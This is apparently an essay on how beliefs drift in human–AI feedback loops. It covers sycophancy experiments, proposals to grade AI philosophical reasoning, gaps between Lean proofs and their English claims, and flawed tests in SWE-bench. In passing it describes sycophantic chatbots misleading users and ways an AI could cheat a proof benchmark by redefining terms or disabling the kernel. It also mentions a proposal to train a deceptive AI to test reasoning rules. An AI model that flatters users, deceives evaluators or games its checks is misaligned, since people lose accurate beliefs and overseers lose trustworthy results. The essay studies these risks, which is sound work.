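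Diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned down at all three version changes, though the results for one of them were ambiguous on other measures. Among the heaviest users, version changes were associated with less diversity in all six variants of the analysis, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

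Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They also do not know whether OpenAI trained on these particular conversations, only that the conversations probably resembled ChatGPT use in general. People may have started using a new version for different tasks, because its strengths differ from those of the old one. Even a real loss of diversity would not show that anyone had come to believe something false, because a group that converges on the truth also becomes less diverse.

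### Experiments with people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known human experiments on the loop. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group, who chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time at the start, then did the task with the classifier, answering each trial once before seeing its answer. These first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. When people took the classifier's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

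Two variations separate the effect of trust from the effect of the answers. People who disagreed with the AI changed their answer 33% of the time, but only 17% of the time when told that the same answers came from another person. People who saw human answers changed theirs 11% of the time, but 32% of the time when the answers were labelled "AI". The label alone greatly changed how often people gave way, which supports the view that trust decides. How much of the bias people learned depended on both the label and the answers.

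Another result from the same paper supports the opposing view. The researchers retrained the classifier on labels that were correct except for a 3% lean towards "sad", and its answers leaned by 3% too. When they used random labels with the same 3% lean, the classifier called every set of faces sad. The random labels had no real pattern to learn, so only following the lean improved its predictions. How much an AI system amplifies a bias can therefore depend on the accuracy of its training data, which an external check would improve.

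Trusting an accurate AI can also make people more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with one that guessed about 25 points too high, their estimates rose by about 2 points. The two effects were equally large relative to the starting point, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also found effects in both directions. AI recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes strengthened them in people's decisions, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. A second experiment with twice as many people per group confirmed both effects.

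Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the answers of people influenced by the first, so their experiment covers one turn of the loop and leaves open whether the bias lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier study, by Vicente and Matute, in which an AI's bias persisted in people after its help ended. Participants sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, using clear criteria that they could apply well on their own. Those who worked with a biased AI copied its errors, even though the errors were noticeable and they could have checked for them, and kept making the same errors without the AI. The newer paper itself found that warning people about AI errors reduces how much of the bias they take on.

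The two trust weights may differ a lot. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a language model set up to hold the opposite opinion. The people's opinions shifted slightly, while the model's responses changed substantially. These changes happened within a conversation and not through training, so they do not measure λ1 directly, but a model that gives way easily tends to repeat people's own views back to them.

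*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested how this affects people looking for an answer. Its 557 participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. They proposed a rule, and a chatbot gave them another sequence. When the sequences came from a fixed list, regardless of their guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With default GPT-5.1, 5.9% did, and confidence in that group rose about as much as in the group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the fixed-list group than out of any other, which may have raised its success rate, but the gap is large.

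*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) supports the argument that a chatbot can mislead even a perfect reasoner by tailoring its responses to her views. In the paper's model, the chatbot tailors only some of its responses, but if the user takes them all to be impartial, she can still become more certain of a false belief from one message to the next.

Agreement may also raise people's trust in the AI, which the loop depends on. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic answers rated the AI as more competent and more moral and were more likely to say they would use it again. Qiu and colleagues extended their theorem to trust that changes slowly and showed that lock-in still follows as long as the product stays above 1 by a fixed margin. If agreement keeps increasing trust, a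 loop that starts below the threshold could cross it even if the quality of the evidence doesn't change.

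## The view that reasoning can correct itself without a check

People have abandoned many beliefs because of an argument rather than a test. If AI systems can reason well enough, a belief loop might correct its errors even on questions that no one can test. Bentham's Bulldog defends this possibility for moral questions, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important ones. This is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, and it doesn't cover when such AIs might be built. He also thinks AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if they never reached them.

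*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

### Knowing what no one can test

One of his arguments is that people already know things they cannot verify. For example, they know that stars which have moved beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. He thinks they also know the answers to some difficult philosophical questions. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but their general ability to reason turned out to work on philosophy too. Developers could aim at philosophical skill more directly than evolution did, so AIs might end up with more of it than people have.

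The examples do not support this argument equally well. A reader who replied on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that we believe in the distant stars because of physics. According to a well-supported theory, the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things move away and how fast light travels, so external checks support this belief indirectly. No observation could rule out the five-minute universe, but hardly anyone believes in it. That example shows that people can know something untestable, but not that they can settle a real dispute about it.

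A better example from his list is logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it or it is true by definition. Serious philosophers once held this view, but few do now. A standard objection is that it fails its own test, since observation cannot verify it and it is not true by definition. This argument helped to correct an influential belief without an external check, but it did so by exposing an inconsistency, and many false beliefs are consistent. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, in which case someone who started from the wrong intuitions would remain in error.

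He also answers two objections to the comparison with people. The first is that moral truths may depend on human attitudes, which would give people a special insight into them. He replies that AIs would then find these truths more easily, because what people would value after reflection can be verified. The second is that some truths may be available only to a conscious mind. An AI that cannot feel pain, for instance, might not see why pain is bad. He replies that AIs pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs if that were not enough. But learning intuitions from human writing is a problem in a belief loop, because the model learns the mistaken ones too.

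His remaining arguments are that philosophy can move quickly because it need not wait for experiments, which Dai also finds plausible, and that advanced AI could put some of its effort into inventing better ways to answer untestable questions. The reader who raised the point about stars rejects the first, arguing that moral progress generally comes from contact with the world, because evidence can make a claim more or less likely even when it cannot settle it. On the second, Bentham's Bulldog admits that no such method may exist, or that inventing one may require the ability it is supposed to provide. This is a serious concession, because if people cannot already tell right answers from wrong ones, it is unclear how they would know that an AI's new method worked.

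### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog's own proposal tries to get around this by improving the judges along with the AIs. It works as follows:

1. Human philosophers design evaluations and grade AIs on how well they reason.
2. Developers adjust the AIs to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, and developers adjust that generation in the same way.
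4. Each new generation then grades the one after it.

The graders assess skill rather than agreement with their own opinions. An AI that concluded the Earth was flat would still lose marks, because its reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere.

The ladder needs graders who can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can, since it is easier to see that the British philosopher Derek Parfit did very good work than to match it. The reader on Forethought's newsletter who raised the point about stars said this is not at all obvious. Parfit's readers can also draw on decades of responses from other philosophers, which don't yet exist for a new argument.

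In other fields, recognizing a right answer is not always easier than producing one. The model in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment often produced a right answer that it could not pick out from its other attempts. Checking that a chess move is the best one can take as much work as finding it, because both require working through the opponent's replies. Philosophical arguments may be similar, since an argument is good only if it survives the best objections, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

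Even if people can recognize work better than their own, this ability may weaken at higher levels. Suppose philosophers start at 100 on a scale of skill, and every grader can recognize work up to 10% better than its own. After ten generations, the AIs reach about 259. Now suppose the first graders can recognize work 10 points above their own level, the next graders only 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The AIs never get past 120. A gradual decline can therefore limit how far the AIs improve, even if, as Bentham's Bulldog argues, it would be a bit surprising for the ability to recognize better work to stop abruptly at some point.

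Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also hopes to use people's ability to evaluate reasoning that they could not have produced. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is not writing on its behalf, expects this to be harder in philosophy than in other fields that are hard to test. People can practice judging long-range predictions on short-range or older ones whose results they know. They can also try out arguments for an AI system's safety on systems where a mistake would do less harm. Ethics never provides such feedback. Philosophers can observe which views win acceptance, but they can't learn from this whether the views are right.

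Wei Dai's main worry is that AI will become persuasive faster than it becomes right. Replying to Carlsmith's essay, Dai wrote that human evaluations do not seem safe against an AI optimizing with superhuman ability. A grader with a weakness for elegant prose would get more of it, and the next generation of AI might learn the same weakness from its grader. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, also doubted that AIs could evaluate each other as well as the plan requires.

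Skill may also fail to lead to truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian, who judges actions by moral duties, might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, who judges them by the well-being they produce. The ladder could then produce brilliant defenders of opposite conclusions. He doubts this because he thinks people already have substantive philosophical knowledge that purely formal skill cannot explain. That reply depends on his earlier argument, including its disputed examples.

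### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog considers another proposal, by the researcher Carl Shulman, arguably the most promising. Shulman described it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that publishes a podcast. His idea is to use questions with known answers to improve the reasoning that AIs apply to questions without them:

1. Write rules of reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might be to state a hypothesis before collecting data, and another to consider whether an argument would still seem good if it favored the other political side. An AI model can judge whether an answer follows such rules, as in Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method.
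2. Test how well AIs that follow different rules answer questions whose answers are knowable.
3. Choose rules that work well, preferably a small and simple set, because someone could hide the desired answers in a very long one.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until deception fails and honesty still succeeds.
5. Apply the rules to harder questions. Some of these can come from the past, such as whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics.

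Shulman gives an example of a rule whose value researchers have measured. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, which removes the temptation to hunt for a publishable finding. According to Shulman, these studies hold up when other researchers repeat them, whereas only about half of the studies in prestigious journals do. The repeat studies were external checks, so the example shows that checks can identify good rules, but not that the rules work where no check exists.

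Shulman expects the rules to help with moral disputes too, partly because they often involve factual claims or bad logic. For example, people once argued against admitting women to certain professions on the grounds that women did not want to enter them, but if that had been true, no ban would have been needed. He claims only that extending well-tested rules to hard topics would be better than current practice, probably by a lot.

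Bentham's Bulldog describes a bolder version, in which developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions," or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The AI that did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting would then answer the untestable questions.

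### Whether the winning methods carry over

The most obvious difficulty is that the methods that work best on checkable questions may not work best on others. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits Shulman with many of its ideas, similarly warns that the procedures that lead people to the truth about fuzzy and politically charged topics may differ from those that work on technical ones.

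A contest on checkable questions may also fail to test the rules of reasoning that matter for uncheckable ones. Suppose two AIs do equally well in mathematics and forecasting, but one lets a strong intuition about a single case override a general principle, and the other never does. They could disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and their scores would not show which to trust.

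Bentham's Bulldog replies that if AIs with excellent methods in every other field still cannot do philosophy, it's hard to see what could assure people that any AI had found the right answers. A reader on Forethought's newsletter objected that people can do more than extrapolate from test scores. They can think about how verifiable and unverifiable questions differ, adjust for the difference, and ask whether the AIs' basic philosophical rules seem plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add a test using unverifiable questions whose answers people are confident about. The reader thought this an improvement but said it left open how people should decide which answers count as right. If the confident answers are wrong, the test will favor AIs that share the mistake.

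Even the checkable part of the contest may provide less evidence than it seems to. Shulman notes that training on long-range forecasts runs into a shortage of independent cases because so much of the world is connected, and a contest would have the same problem. Suppose one set of rules gets 90% of 1,000 forecasts right and another gets 84%. If the forecasts are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and luck is an unlikely explanation. But if the forecasts all depend on the same few recessions and wars, they might provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones. The standard error would then be about 11 points, and the six-point lead would be very weak evidence that the first set of rules is better. Shulman points out that unconnected events, such as the romantic lives of 100 million people, would supply far more data, but skill at predicting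 those may be less relevant to philosophy.

### Agreement among AIs

Bentham's Bulldog would also check whether the AIs on the ladder agree with each other and whether his different proposals lead to the same answers. He takes agreement between models that reason differently as evidence that an answer is true, and he would not trust answers on which they differ. The 2024 Forethought post suggests that groups with different political loyalties could train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the results converge.

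Having rival developers would remove one shared source of error, since no single company could influence all the answers. But their models would still learn from much of the same human writing and could share its mistakes. A reader of the earlier essay on Forethought's newsletter asked which bodies would audit the models for drift in their values or, worse, for a consensus between them.

Carlsmith also raises the possibility that some philosophical questions have no objectively correct answer. He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, as in asking whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to do this, only ways that particular people would endorse on reflection. Agreement among AIs would then show that they had learned similar habits of reasoning, and it would matter whose habits those were. In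 a related objection, Dai argues that philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, so developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce them all. He finds neither acceptable. Someone has to make that choice at the first step of the ladder, when picking the human graders.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views disagree less about proofs and working code than about fields where tests are weak or missing. In those fields the view that reasoning can correct itself is also the hardest to test, because anyone who claims that AIs have moved people closer to the truth needs some way of knowing what the truth is. The main disagreements are:

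| Question | External checks decide | Trust decides | Reasoning can correct itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What removes an error? | A result that does not depend on anyone's beliefs | Low enough mutual trust for new evidence to keep its weight | A better argument |
| Is a good check enough? | Yes, if it is unbiased and people or developers use it | Not if people give the result little weight against what others report | It helps, partly by showing which methods of reasoning work |
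| What happens to untestable beliefs? | They drift, or follow whatever is persuasive | They depend on who relies on whom | They can approach the truth if the reasoning is good |
| What does agreement among AIs show? | Little, unless something outside the loop has tested them | Perhaps only that they have counted the same evidence repeatedly | Something about the truth, if they reason in different ways |
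| What would most improve the loop? | More checks, and less biased ones | Less mutual reliance, or sharing evidence instead of conclusions | AIs that reason better, and better ways to judge their reasoning |

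## Does a machine-checked proof establish what people believe it does?

All three views treat proofs as the easiest case because a proof checker is a strict external check. But the checker tests a statement in a formal language, while most people believe a sentence in English. The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what people conclude when a claim passes it. Most of the remaining risk with proofs comes from this gap.

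### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant behind many recent AI results in mathematics. Using it starts with formalization, which means translating a statement from ordinary mathematical language into one that a proof checker can read. For example, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can therefore start from a = r + r and b = s + s, and it has to supply a number that gives a + b when doubled. Lean accepts r + s after confirming that (r + s) + (r + s) equals (r + r) + (s + s), but it would reject r + s + 1.

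People and AI systems usually write short commands that make Lean search for the logical steps of a proof. The programs behind those commands are large and may have bugs, but this does little harm, because they must produce a complete proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. As long as the kernel works, it will reject every bad proof, no matter how many a model submits.

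The kernel also accepts a few axioms without proof; Lean has three standard ones. A finished proof therefore establishes that the formal statement, with its definitions exactly as written, follows from the axioms.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how strict the procedure has to be when the author of a proof might cheat. They test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI could cheat by redefining a term so that the problem becomes trivial, or by switching off the kernel. To prevent this, they use Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator requires the theorem and every definition under it to match a trusted copy, rejects any axiom beyond the standard three, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated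 environment it runs in. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero.

### Where error can still enter

One source of error is mistranslating a statement into Lean. Lean gives every expression a value, even where ordinary mathematics gives none, so that authors don't have to keep proving that a formula makes sense. On the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, division rounds down, and dividing by zero gives zero.

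| Expression | Ordinary value | Value in Lean, on natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3 | −1 | 0 |
| (2 − 3)² | 1 | 0 |
| 2² − 2·2·3 + 3² | 1 | 9 |
| 7 / 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 / 0 | None | 0 |

The second and third rows are the two sides of the school identity (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², which is false for natural numbers in Lean. A careless translation can also make a hard question easy. Suppose mathematicians want to know whether one quantity minus another is ever negative. If the formal version uses natural numbers, a one-line proof shows that it never is, for any two quantities. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the theorem does not answer the mathematicians' question.

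The same convention applies in advanced mathematics. If an integral has no finite value, Mathlib sets it to zero. A fluid's energy depends on the integral of its squared speed, so a fluid with infinite energy would satisfy a formal condition that only requires this integral to stay below some limit. A careful author also requires the integral to converge.

A wrong definition can cause a similar problem. Suppose someone defines a prime as a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, a definition that includes 1. The theorem that every whole number has a prime factor then becomes trivial, because 1 divides everything. The theorem would still look normal to anyone who did not read the definition.

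A theorem can also have hypotheses that cannot all be true. For example, a theorem might assume that a temperature rises at every moment and also repeats every 24 hours. Tonight's midnight temperature would then be both higher than last night's and equal to it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the temperature is always 40 degrees, and another that it is always 10. This contradiction is obvious, but one among twenty technical conditions could be very hard to see.

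Added axioms are easier to catch. An author can declare the desired theorem as an axiom, or leave the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. A bug in the kernel could let a false step through, and the usual protection is to run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

Software can help with the other problems but cannot settle them alone. An author can show that a theorem's hypotheses do not contradict each other by constructing an example that satisfies them all and getting Lean to accept it. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem means what people think it does.

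### Proving the easier problem

A correct formal proof can still fail to prove what was intended, as happened with Erdős problem 124, which concerns sums of powers. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the problem. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the formal statement.

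Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, found that the proof was correct and that it settled a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper. Bloom compared the solved version to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before.

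Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. In a longer extract on Hacker News, Tao adds that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and omitted the hypothesis in two of them. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the website, and Bloom's verdict supports him. The omission therefore seems to have been in Erdős's own text. The formalization reproduced it exactly, so anyone who checked the Lean code only against the website would have found nothing wrong.

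A larger attempt gives a rough idea of how often resolving a formal statement fails to settle the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in one public Lean collection. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, and four of those problems count as unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, the word "density" has several readings. The agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another, and a third is still open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138. So for three of the seven problems, "the AI solved it" would have been too strong or would have needed an explanation. Each formal statement captured something that people had asked, so this is not a rate of mistranslation, and seven problems are too few to generalize from.

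Some mathematicians now write or check the statements themselves as a precaution. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that when Alexeev used Aristotle on problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". For the benchmark, Bloom personally reviewed every statement that software had translated.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. A solver may do this by proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* lists all four with Lean versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth solutions always exist, and proving C or D would show that breakdown can occur.

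OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an unreleased model had proved statements C and D. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found an argument in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

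Quanta Magazine's headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) is right by Clay's definition. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without an outside force. A reader of the headline could easily conclude that a fluid can break down without one, which this theorem does not show.

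*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that by September 20 its author could find no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms and confirmed that its statements matched Clay's C and D.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) compares the Lean code with OpenAI's 166-page paper and finds that they do not match. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function using the derivatives of another function. To control m derivatives of the first, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the second, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so Lean has verified a weaker lemma. The Lean version needs the extra derivative because it sums an infinite series whose terms shrink faster than those in the paper's series. The Lean code also proves a different bound on a pressure term,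 by a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check does not show that the paper is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong. Their example is the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted it, which confirms the theorem but not the original argument. A procedure that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result does not require the model to preserve the original reasoning, and favors replacing that reasoning if it is faulty.

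They also argue that faithful translation is harder, in general, than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This worst-case result rules out a translator that handles every possible mathematical text, but it gives little indication of how often a good translator will fail on ordinary ones.

The mismatch probably does not threaten the main theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof also reaches its conclusion without the stronger lemma. But a mathematician who used that lemma from the paper in other work would wrongly believe it had been machine-checked.

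### The October manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that some unformalized results could contain issues. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If that share applies to the 372 families, about 216 had only written arguments.

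Corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject a formal proof containing a sign error of this kind. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, and that a company representative said about half the results had been published without full verification. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only the problems OpenAI found first, and the true number may be much higher.

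Reading the rest will take a long time. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the paper. The colleague said a journal editor would have thrown the paper away. Where a Lean proof exists, he could at least find out whether the theorem was true.

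He could not find out from Lean whether the result was new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used existing ideas without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found published proofs that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The proofs were sound, but the belief that they were new came from the label "open" on Bloom's website, which Bloom said meant only that he did not know of a solution.

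### Later claims

OpenAI announced on October 26 that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical footing. This is half of another Clay problem, and the proof does not address the other half, about the masses of the particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem. They said on November 10 that they were satisfied, although they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Their judgment of the statement matters because the problem is difficult to state in Lean. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection, marks its own Yang–Mills statement as incomplete and not a valid target.

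On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He admits he does not yet fully understand the proof, which exists as computer code. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force, the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that most people have in mind.

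Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the two teams has reported confirming that either formal statement matches the real problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. Both could be true if the specialists certified only the code. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis should be fairly easy to check, because Mathlib already defines the function it concerns and the rest is short. The Navier–Stokes claim is less secure, because its team has not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

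### How this loop corrects itself

Lean rejects every proof of a false theorem, no matter how many web pages repeat the theorem, just as a broken function keeps crashing. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code is public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can check it without taking the company's word. A fault in a statement is also easy to correct once someone has found it. For example, they can add the hypothesis that Erdős left out of problem 124 and run the old proof against the new statement. The proof will fail unless it also covers the harder version.

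Finding the fault takes a person who knows the original question. That person has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than reading the proof. The Yang–Mills code is about a million lines long, but the physicists finished their review in about two weeks. Independent translations can also help. If someone proved in Lean that OpenAI's version of statement C implies DeepMind's, a translation error would survive only if both teams had made it.

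Lean does not check the prose around a formal proof. The four-derivative lemma can pass from OpenAI's paper into textbooks, summaries and the training data of later models, and rerunning the Lean code will not reveal that it differs from the lemma Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the two texts, which they describe as delicate and highly time-consuming work. Training against Lean may not make models better at this comparison, because Lean gives feedback on whether a model has proved a formal statement, but not on whether that statement means the same thing as the English one.

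## Do passing tests show that code is right?

A Lean proof covers every case that its statement describes, while a software test checks whether a program gives the expected output for one chosen input. People can also write formal proofs about programs, but most developers rely on tests, so the specification gap for code includes every untested input.

### Three tests that pass

Suppose an AI writes a function that counts the working days between two dates. The function counts every day, including the first and the last, and subtracts two for every full seven days. A developer tests it on three date ranges, each starting on a Monday. The table adds a fourth range that the developer did not test.

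| Period | Days in all | Function's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monday to the next Monday | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Monday to Friday of the next week | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Friday to the next Monday | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth period contains a weekend but no full week, so the function subtracts nothing. It is wrong for 27 of the 49 combinations of starting and ending days of the week. But a hundred more tests on periods that started on a Monday and ended on a weekday would all have passed.

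In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch (a set of edits to existing code) "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests. It is correct only if the patched program does what it should in every situation it has to handle. Adding tests makes a plausible patch more likely to be correct, but only if the tests' expected results are right.

Those results may come from a person, a trusted version of the program, or the AI that wrote the code. An AI that misreads a request can write a function and tests that agree but are both wrong. The tests really do run, but the standard of correctness then comes from inside the loop. The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an early setup for repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the patched program helped judge its own tests.

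### Rejecting right code and accepting wrong code

Tests can also reject correct code. If a request for a function that counts days doesn't say whether to include the last day, a test might require 4 for Monday to Friday and fail a function that returns 5, which is also reasonable. The user may then throw away good code, and anyone who relies on the test score will underrate the system. Training a model against such a test teaches it to guess the habits of the person who wrote the test.

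A test that accepts wrong code leaves the user with a false belief and a passing result that seems to support it, and training a model with that test rewards the mistake.

When a system makes repeated attempts, accepting wrong code also does more damage than rejecting right code, as *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out. Suppose a system keeps writing solutions and hands over the first one that passes. If 20% of its solutions are right and another 5% are wrong but pass, one in five of the solutions it hands over will be wrong, however many attempts it makes. If the tests instead accepted no wrong code but rejected half of the right code, every solution it handed over would be right, but it would need ten attempts on average, compared with five under perfect tests.

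### The SWE-bench audits

The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from the public history of 12 Python projects. Each task gives an AI the code and an "issue", which is a fault report or feature request. The AI writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some of the tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and the others check behavior that should not change.

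OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks in 2024 and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that this review measured only whether tests rejected valid patches. Outside researchers later looked for the opposite error, and one group found that at least one incorrect patch passed the tests for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch need not have. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions, which makes many valid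 solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task did not describe.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model kept failing. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and 362 tasks were not audited. Selecting failed tasks also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct code, because a test that accepts wrong code tends to make a task look solved and would rarely have been reviewed.

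OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Models' best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

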